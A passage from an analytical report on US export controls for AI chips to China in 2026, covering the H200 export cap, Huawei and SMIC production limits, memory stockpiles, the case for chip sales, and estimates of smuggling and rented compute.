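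His argument was strong for new chips, because all three HBM makers had sold out for the year, but it did not apply to the H200s that Nvidia already had in stock.

### The cap at half of American volume

The rule also limits total exports to China and Macau. For each chip model, the TPP exported there cannot exceed half the TPP delivered to American customers for use in the United States since the model's launch. Every H200 has the same TPP, so Nvidia may export one H200 for every two it has delivered to those customers.

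Nvidia doesn't publish these deliveries. The Institute for Progress started with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumed that about half, or roughly 2.1 million, were H200s, and that 75% of those went to the United States:

$$2.1 \text{ million} \times 0.75 \times 0.5 = 787{,}500$$

The H200 cap depends heavily on the chip's assumed share. If H200s were 40% of the 4.3 million, the cap would be about 645,000, and at 60% it would be about 970,000. The institute put the likely upper limit for the H200 and AMD's MI325X together at one million chips. The AMD chip adds little, since its own cap is only about 29,600.

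The cap will hardly grow, because American customers have moved on to newer chips. Nvidia sold 23,000 chips of the H200's generation outside China in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of them were H200s and 75% went to the United States, they would raise the cap by fewer than 9,000 chips.

The cap also stops Nvidia from selling another chip made only for China, as it did with the H20, at least if the chip needs a licence. Its cap would be zero, because the cap is half of a chip's American sales and it would have none.

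The cap is a poor measure of scarcity, though, because it depends on past deliveries rather than on who is waiting for chips now. It would be the same in a shortage as in a glut. It mainly keeps China's supply of a given chip model below America's.

### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves, a laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States. It checks that their speed, memory and links to other chips are no better than the exporter has stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale.

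TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but because of the testing requirement, Nvidia must bring the chips to the United States before exporting them to China. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and a shipment sent directly from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial. The U.S. government collects its share of the proceeds by charging a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country, according to Reuters.

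### What happened to the H200

Nvidia began making more H200s before it knew whether it could deliver them. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the company had "fired up our supply chain". In March, after making about 250,000, Nvidia paused production and reportedly moved capacity to its Rubin chips. The Institute for Progress reported that Huang announced a restart after Nvidia had obtained approvals from Chinese regulators.

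These approvals must have been narrow, because few chips entered China over the following months. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of chips for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. According to AsiaOne, the officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

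Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by early November, while about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November, Kress told investors that Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments to China but did not say whether they would resume. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

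Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Nvidia's board had meanwhile set up a committee on national security risks and compliance with export controls. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told them that Nvidia would now be especially careful, to avoid new accusations that it was too close to China.

Chinese companies also found a product that the H200 rule may not cover. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export limits. The order is worth over $35 billion at list price. If these cards need no licence, Nvidia doesn't have to certify anything about American supply, even though making them also takes factory capacity.

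### Which limit held back exports

Several limits applied to the H200 at once, and the lowest one decided how many China could get.

| Quantity | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026 | more than 2 million |
| Nvidia's stock plus new production by March | about 950,000 |
| BIS cap | about 787,500 |
| Beijing's reported limit | fewer than 200,000 |
| Licensed sales in the quarter to October | about 90,000 |

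Beijing's limit was about a quarter of the American cap. From May at the latest, then, the Chinese government was probably the main obstacle.

The chips in Hong Kong support this conclusion. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing, so Nvidia needed American licences to send H200s there legally. If it had them, BIS had already licensed about three-quarters of the number the cap allows, and Chinese officials stopped the chips at the last step. But the figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people, and nobody has published the licences. At $27,000 each, that many chips would be worth about $16 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter, so Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sold.

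The cause of the delay in the first months of 2026 is harder to judge, because either government could have held up the sales alone. American officials were still processing applications, and Beijing was already telling companies that it would approve imports only in special cases. Nvidia's decision in November is also hard to explain. With 600,000 chips waiting, it had little reason to send more, but Huang had just resigned and Congress was examining the company's ties to China. Politics in Washington may have determined the timing, even if Beijing's refusal had already removed most of the business.

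There is no public sign that BIS refused a licence because American companies were short of chips. The supply certifications may still have deterred applications, since companies rarely apply for licences they expect to be refused. The certifications would matter much more if Beijing opened its market. Nvidia could then sell its existing stock fairly quickly, but it would need new H200s to meet the rest of the demand. Given the chip shortage in 2026, it could hardly have certified honestly that producing these would not reduce supply to American customers.

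The shortage affected exports through Nvidia's own decisions. When Chinese approval did not come, the company had other customers waiting for Rubin, so it lost little by moving capacity away from the H200. If demand had been weak, it would have had more reason to keep making H200s while it waited for approval.

Beijing's refusal was partly a response to the American reversals over the H20 in 2025, which gave Chinese officials good reason not to let their companies depend on American chips.

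### Sales to partner countries

Chip sales to friendly countries can also delay deliveries to American companies. But the January rule's certifications apply only to sales to China and Macau, and Banks said the GAIN AI Act would not restrict exports to allies. Nvidia faces no comparable supply test when it sells Blackwells to Saudi Arabia, although American companies are far more likely to want those chips than H200s.

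The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited many such sales. It exempted 18 close allies and capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with higher limits for approved companies. American cloud companies that wanted special permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

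Officials designed these caps mainly to stop China from getting compute through other countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. In a shortage, the caps would also have sent more chips to American and allied buyers. If Nvidia could not sell a chip to a company in Malaysia, it could have sold it in Virginia or Japan almost immediately. With plentiful supply, it would have lost the sale. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, so nobody saw either effect.

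In May 2025, Trump agreed to large chip sales in the Gulf. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. If all 500,000 chips were B200s, they would equal about 1.15 million H100s a year, more than all the H200s that the January rule lets China buy.

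Whether the United States loses that compute depends on who uses it. American companies would run 80% of the chips, and some of those would probably serve users in the United States. The 100,000 chips a year for G42, equal to about 230,000 H100s, are a clearer loss. The Emirates also promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as their own, but these won't help much if there are too few chips to fill them.

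The Gulf states have money and energy, and they can often prepare sites quickly. If American data centres aren't ready, sending chips to Abu Dhabi gets them into use sooner and may not delay anyone. Selling to partners also gives them less reason to buy from Huawei. When American sites are ready, however, each chip sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for those sites.

The first approvals were much smaller than the agreement suggested. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

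There is a reasonable case for treating partners differently from China. Refusing a chip to China weakens a rival and, in a shortage, may also give an American company another chip. Refusing one to a partner has only the second effect. If the aim is to keep the United States and its partners ahead of China, moving chips among them makes little difference unless a partner lets China use its chips.

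### The bills of December 2026

House members introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, soon after Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act and ten days after Trump's H200 announcement. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, the bill would require individual licences for powerful data-centre chips going to countries of concern and let Congress block a sale by joint resolution. Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026.

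FDD Action (2026), a national security lobbying group, backed the Senate bill because it would give Congress more oversight of chip sales. The group objected especially to sales to China "at the expense of American innovators". In July, Senator Jim Banks got the bill into the Senate's defence bill for 2027. An article on his website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the new version shortened a ban on Blackwell-class sales from two years to 18 months and that much of the technology industry opposed it.

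Support for the bill grew in early December 2026, after senators questioned Huang about smuggled chips and his ties to China. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. It included the AI OVERWATCH Act; the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their chips; and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. The defence bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

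BIS already presumes that it will deny licences for Blackwell chips, so the 18-month ban would not immediately reduce sales to China. The ban would stop the president from allowing Blackwell sales as part of a trade deal, as Trump did with the H200. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the Act also writes the administration's existing chip restrictions into law. If the final text includes the supply certifications, a later administration could not drop them without Congress.

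If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban will last until about June 2028. Kress expects supply to limit Nvidia's sales until at least January 2028. The ban would therefore probably cost Nvidia little for most of its term, because other customers would be waiting for the same chips. If supply catches up in early 2028, the ban would cost the company more in its last few months.

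## Whether China can replace the chips it is denied

An export ban reduces China's computing power only if Chinese companies can't replace the missing chips. Replacement here means using accelerators that China designs and makes itself, not smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad. That requires a good enough design and factories that can build it in large numbers. China has got much further with design than with production.

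### A good chip and enough chips

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, makes about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces. The newest of its Ascend accelerators, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI.

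Huawei's disadvantage is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that the top version of Huawei's 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the 950, but the same memory bandwidth. Running models depends more on memory bandwidth than training does, so the 950 is more competitive at running models than at training them.

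Customers can also make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 GPUs with very fast links, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends, and a Huawei system due at the end of 2026 will join up to 8,192. At that size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so the software has to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. The Institute for Progress noted in its 2025 paper on Blackwell exports that CloudMatrix uses about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell servers for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, though, and it offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that bought domestic chips, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*.

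Software is a bigger weakness. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, performed about 60% as well as an H100. Based on its specifications, it should perform about 80% as well.

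Huawei is unlikely to make enough chips in 2026 to offset their weaker performance. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascends that year, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, a gap of about 25 times.

### Advanced wafers without the newest machines

TSMC prints its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to draw fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors.

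SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the 3-nanometre process TSMC uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

SMIC also loses more of its chips to defects. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of dies that work, or yield, falls exponentially with their size:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

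Here *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those chips work, *D* is about 0.0026, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

The same defect rate helps explain the design of the Ascend 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and 18% of these dies would work. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and 35% of them would work. The 950 is slower, but SMIC would get about twice as much computing power from each wafer by making it instead of the 910C. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so the 70% is an assumption. The Institute for Progress cites yield estimates for Ascend chips as low as 5%.

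Despite these losses, SMIC may be able to make more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone chips take much of this capacity, but a modest share would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a year. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's advanced wafer capacity in 2025, after adjusting for quality. SMIC's advanced capacity is very small by world standards, but it did not limit Ascend production as long as memory was scarcer.

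At first, Huawei didn't have to rely on SMIC because it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, using a shell company to get around the export controls. Each 910C needs two dies, so this stock was enough for up to 1.45 million chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months.

### Memory and the foreign stockpile

China also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced controls on it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between the announcement and the deadline, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. In all, China obtained about 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million chips.

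Samsung had spare HBM because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator companies. By 2026 it had sold its whole output in advance. Because of the worldwide shortage, foreign memory makers now have less reason to look for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stock during 2026.

After that, China will depend mainly on CXMT, its largest memory maker. CXMT was expected to make just under 15% of the world's DRAM in 2026, but most of its lines can't make HBM without additional machines. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

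The shortage also makes this switch more expensive, because CXMT gives up some profitable sales of ordinary memory whenever it converts a line to HBM. Ordinary memory has become so scarce that American PC companies are looking to CXMT for supplies, the Institute for Progress reported in March 2026. The Chinese government can push CXMT to convert anyway, and a state chip fund has put $2 billion into the company.

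Huawei responded to the memory shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT has HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second and probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's input, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less bandwidth than generating the answer. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, half of its estimated output, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed phone-like memory as unsuitable for leading models.

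### Why controls on machines and memory may matter more

The worldwide shortage exists because demand has grown faster than manufacturing capacity. China has a second shortage because companies that could sell it EUV machines, HBM or advanced wafers aren't allowed to. This second shortage would continue even if TSMC and SK Hynix had idle production lines.

To estimate the effect of the HBM controls, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone, and more than 5 million if it had enough HBM for every die that SMIC could make. The difference is about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times the 787,500 or so H200s that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule lets Nvidia export. The estimate is best treated as an upper limit because it depends on SMIC raising its output very quickly, but even a quarter of it would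 be more than the H200 cap.

A control on machines also lasts longer. If the United States refuses to export a lithography machine, China loses all the chips that machine could have made over many years, whereas refusing to export an H200 denies it only one chip. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, which makes it far harder to smuggle than a box of GPUs. Without controls on machines, a ban on finished chips would mainly send Chinese customers to Chinese factories, which could expand to serve them.

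During the 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls. It did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues. They took this as a sign that Beijing also saw memory as the bottleneck.

Exports of finished chips partly undo the memory controls. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM3e, which American companies can't sell to China separately. The full quota of 787,500 H200s would contain 4.7 million stacks, more than twice the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026.

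The machine controls also have gaps. When the United States adds new restrictions, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. In 2025, ASML could still sell China an older DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre chips. The Institute for Progress wants the United States and its allies to stop all sales of the DUV immersion machines used for advanced chips, and the MATCH Act in the December 2026 defence bill would press allies in that direction. Such a ban would cost the allies more than withholding H200s costs the United States, because many of the main Japanese toolmakers get well over 40% of their revenue from China.

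### How many chips China makes

Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government publishes production figures, and estimates for the same year differ by a factor of four or more. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources, who said Huawei would make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

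The table converts these estimates into H100-equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.8, the older 910B as 0.4 and a 950 as 0.5. Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress made their own conversions.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | up to 160,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | up to 320,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 580,000 |
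| **2026** | | |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| Institute for Progress, all of China | not given | about 250,000 |
| Huawei's plan for the 910C | 600,000 | about 480,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | about 650,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | about 1.3 million |

The lower numbers for 2025 may leave out chips that Huawei built from TSMC's dies. McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis as predicting 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the SemiAnalysis report, by Patel and colleagues, gives about that range for 2026 and 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000.

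For 2026, most of the difference comes from memory. Epoch AI added up the chips that Huawei could make from each source:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which needs no HBM
- 430,000 of the 910C, using the foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 of the 950DT, using Chinese HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT, using newly smuggled HBM

Epoch AI's number for Chinese HBM is close to that of Patel and colleagues, who had expected the stockpile to be gone by the end of 2025. The other sources are less certain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls this part highly speculative. The 750,000 comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. Epoch AI's total matches the 1.5 million that The Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship, but this is weak confirmation if both numbers come from Huawei's own targets.

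The Institute for Progress wrote that the H200 rule could give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China could make in 2026, based on exports of up to a million chips. On Epoch AI's numbers, a million H200s would only slightly exceed Huawei's output and would roughly equal China's total. The institute's ratio is closer to the mark for what China can make without foreign parts. A million H200s would provide about eight times the computing power of the Ascends made with Chinese HBM, or about twice if the 950PR is also counted. These higher ratios become more relevant as the stockpile runs out.

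Chinese buyers are short of chips. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues in November 2026 that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. The 98% may cover all of SMIC's lines, including the many that make older kinds of chip, so it doesn't prove that advanced wafers have become the bottleneck. The waiting times are better evidence of a shortage, because they show that Chinese companies want more domestic accelerators than they can get, whichever input is limiting production.

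### How far China could get by 2030

To replace the chips China is denied, Huawei only has to make up for what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, not match Nvidia. Those companies ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Other Chinese designers might bring the total to around 1.5 million. That would still be less than China tried to import in 2026, and Chinese companies will presumably want much more by 2028.

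In the same forecast, Nvidia makes about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. CXMT's expansion should cut Nvidia's usable HBM from 73 times Huawei's to 11 times over the same period. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster, and the arithmetic they provide per gigabyte of memory will rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. More Chinese memory would therefore narrow the gap in computing power less than the gap in memory.

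Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking two or more layers of processor circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, while TSMC plans to start making such chips in 2028, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1–2% of stacks of full-sized AI dies would. Huawei's first Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030.

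In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030. In an optimistic case for China's memory industry, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could still make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026. The United States would have a large lead, but that lead would not stop China from building any system that needs only as much compute as American companies use today.

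These forecasts could be too low. In 2025, Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, but they did not expect it to build so many with slower memory.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, have argued that the United States should sell China some of its chips. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

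Sacks argued in 2025 that banning even Nvidia's weaker chips would give Huawei the whole Chinese market. Huawei could use the profits to improve its chips and then compete with American companies abroad. Huang has often pointed out that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they work on American chips, their programs and techniques will run best on those chips everywhere.

Their case has four premises:

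1. Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia will buy less from Huawei.
2. With fewer customers, Huawei and its suppliers will earn less and improve more slowly.
3. Developers who use Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, so China will remain dependent.
4. Chinese revenue will pay for American research.

Huawei's own account gives the argument some support. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, said the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. If Nvidia had kept selling its best chips in China, few Chinese AI companies would have had a reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software.

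### Whether imports would take customers from Huawei

The main objection is that Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can produce, so a Chinese company that buys an H200 will usually have it in addition to its Ascend chips. The Institute for Progress made this argument in December 2025, shortly before Trump approved H200 exports.

Let *K* be the amount of compute that Chinese makers can produce in a year, *D* the amount that Chinese buyers want and *I* the amount they import. Domestic sales, *S*, are then:

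$$S = \min(K,\ D - I)$$

China can make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei plus output from other makers. Chinese companies also ordered more than 2 million H200s, so total demand was at least 3.1 million. Nvidia could therefore have sold them 2 million H200s without reducing Chinese chipmakers' sales.

The BIS rule allows less than half of that. Exports under the cap would increase China's compute but leave Huawei with as many customers as before. To take business from Huawei, Nvidia would have to sell China well over 2 million chips a year. During a shortage, American buyers could lose up to 1.7 H100-equivalents for each one Nvidia made. They would still have far more chips than China, as Huang wants, but would wait longer for them.

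This calculation leaves out prices. Even if Huawei sold just as many Ascends, competition from the H200 could force it to charge less, leaving it less money for research. Chinese companies may also have ordered more H200s than they needed, in which case imports would start to displace Ascends sooner.

Supporters of chip sales to China can also reply that Huawei's future matters more than its sales in 2026. New factories take years to build, so SMIC and CXMT must decide now how much capacity to build for 2028. If they expected Nvidia to supply the Chinese market by then, they might build less. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, cites experts who see a similar effect from the November restrictions, which hurt Chinese labs in the short term but add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips.

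However, investors would have to believe that American supply would last, which is hard after the reversals over the H20. And if Washington wants China to depend on American chips so that it can cut off supply later, the Chinese government has good reason to pay for a replacement now. Patel and colleagues argue that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the chip controls and that imports won't slow it. In their view, American chips would cover the shortfall until Chinese factories could meet demand.

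Huawei's spending in 2024 supports them. Despite Nvidia's large H20 sales in China that year, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment, 27% more than in 2023. It had bought almost none in 2022. But Chinese companies knew in 2024 that they could not buy Nvidia's best chips and might lose access to the others, so Huawei's spending doesn't show what it would have done if they could have bought freely.

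### Software habits and American research

Scarcity affects the argument about software less. A lab with only a few thousand Ascends can still learn to use them, report their faults and help Huawei fix CANN. Nvidia built much of its lead by learning from demanding customers. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could help Huawei in the same way, partly because their lack of compute forces them to get as much as possible out of each chip. It adds that the labs still choose Nvidia when they can, which suggests that importing more Nvidia chips would slow the process.

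China has already begun to replace the chips it is denied. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that developers were adapting more models to Chinese chips, which had begun to run popular models and were starting to be used for training. The Institute for Progress points out that the Chinese government made DeepSeek work with Huawei even though DeepSeek already had Nvidia chips. The institute thinks Chinese labs will now support Huawei's software whether or not the United States sells them chips, but that better software won't help much while Huawei can't make enough chips.

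That last point holds for 2026, but it will weaken if Huawei makes many more chips by 2030, because software written now will then be running on them. This is probably the strongest part of the case for sales. Some of the benefit doesn't require exports to China, since Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips abroad also write for CUDA, though the November 2026 rule restricts those rentals too.

The argument that export controls hurt American research is weak while the chip shortage lasts. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire, and losing a market that large would normally leave less money for research. But other customers are waiting for the same chips, so sales to China would add little revenue unless Chinese buyers paid more.

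### Market shares and self-reliance

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. An analyst at Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia's share was 55% for all of 2025. By July 2026, Chinese makers had more than half of the market, though Nvidia still led in frontier training (Li, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026). That autumn, Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

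Analysts expect Huawei and its rival Cambricon to gain a much larger share of China's AI chip market, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that goes further, with Chinese-made accelerators supplying 90% of the domestic market (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

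Chinese chipmakers' rising market share does not show that China is replacing most of the chips it lost. Huawei took over much of Nvidia's market after the United States restricted Nvidia's sales, which appears to support Huang and Sacks. But if Nvidia sold nothing in China, Chinese makers would have almost the whole market even if they made only a tenth of the chips the country wanted.

The shares also depend on whether one counts chips or computing power. Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. That put Nvidia ahead by five to one in chips, but by only about two to one in H100-equivalents if its chips were mostly H20s, which are slow at arithmetic. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments that year at 507,000, which would make Huawei the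 larger supplier in H100-equivalents, though the H20 had faster memory and much better software. None of these figures includes smuggled chips, which reached China in large numbers, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

Beijing has done as much as Washington to shrink Nvidia's share of the Chinese market since the middle of 2025. It discouraged purchases of the H20, banned another reduced-performance Nvidia chip and then held back most H200s. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) concluded in June that American companies would no longer dominate that market, even though Washington had approved sales. Sacks said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

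McGuire thought China had refused the H20 to get the United States to offer something better. That was plausible in December 2025, when the United States offered the H200. It's less convincing a year later, since China also kept out most of the H200s while its own companies waited for chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia chips mainly in their overseas operations, while American licences required them to use the chips in China. Chinese officials later considered a limited quota for training chips. They could use it to let in only as many American chips as Huawei couldn't replace, and reduce the number as Huawei's output grew. Nvidia's sales would then help China through its shortage without taking customers from Huawei.

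## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Some Chinese companies use Nvidia's best accelerators without an American licence, either buying them from smugglers or renting them in data centres outside China. The law has treated these two forms of leakage very differently.

Sending a controlled chip to China without a licence is illegal, but renting one abroad was mostly legal until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Whether a shipment needed a licence depended on who owned the chips. Nvidia needed one to ship H100s to a Malaysian data centre that belonged to ByteDance, but not to one that a Malaysian company owned and rented to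 ByteDance.

### What a shortage does to leakage

Chinese buyers who can't get chips legally pay smugglers a premium. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. A ban creates some premium even when chips are plentiful, because smugglers charge for the risk. A shortage probably raises the premium further, because smugglers have to compete with lawful buyers for scarce chips.

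Smuggling profits are large compared with what the US government spends on catching smugglers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that three reported cases had brought in about $140 million in profit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

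A shortage should also make smuggling easier to prevent. When Nvidia has more orders than chips, it can turn away a questionable customer at little cost. But Grunewald (2026) found in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need and got them anyway.

Smuggled and rented chips come from the same limited production, so a chip used by a Chinese developer narrows the American lead equally whether it was smuggled into Shenzhen or is rented in Malaysia.

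A Chinese company that rents chips in a foreign data centre doesn't have to move them or find power for them. But its access is less secure than with smuggled chips, which nobody can recall, because a government can press the data centre to end the rental. Writing for CNAS, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them.

### Estimates of smuggling

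Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for them and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 suspicious shipments from 2023 to 2025 worth about $13.4 million. These totals are tiny, but smugglers have good reason to keep chips out of such records, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named.

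CNAS instead extrapolated from known cases. It modelled two kinds of smuggler: small shell companies that buy from resellers, and larger cloud companies that act as fronts. It used random values for uncertain inputs, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, and got a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

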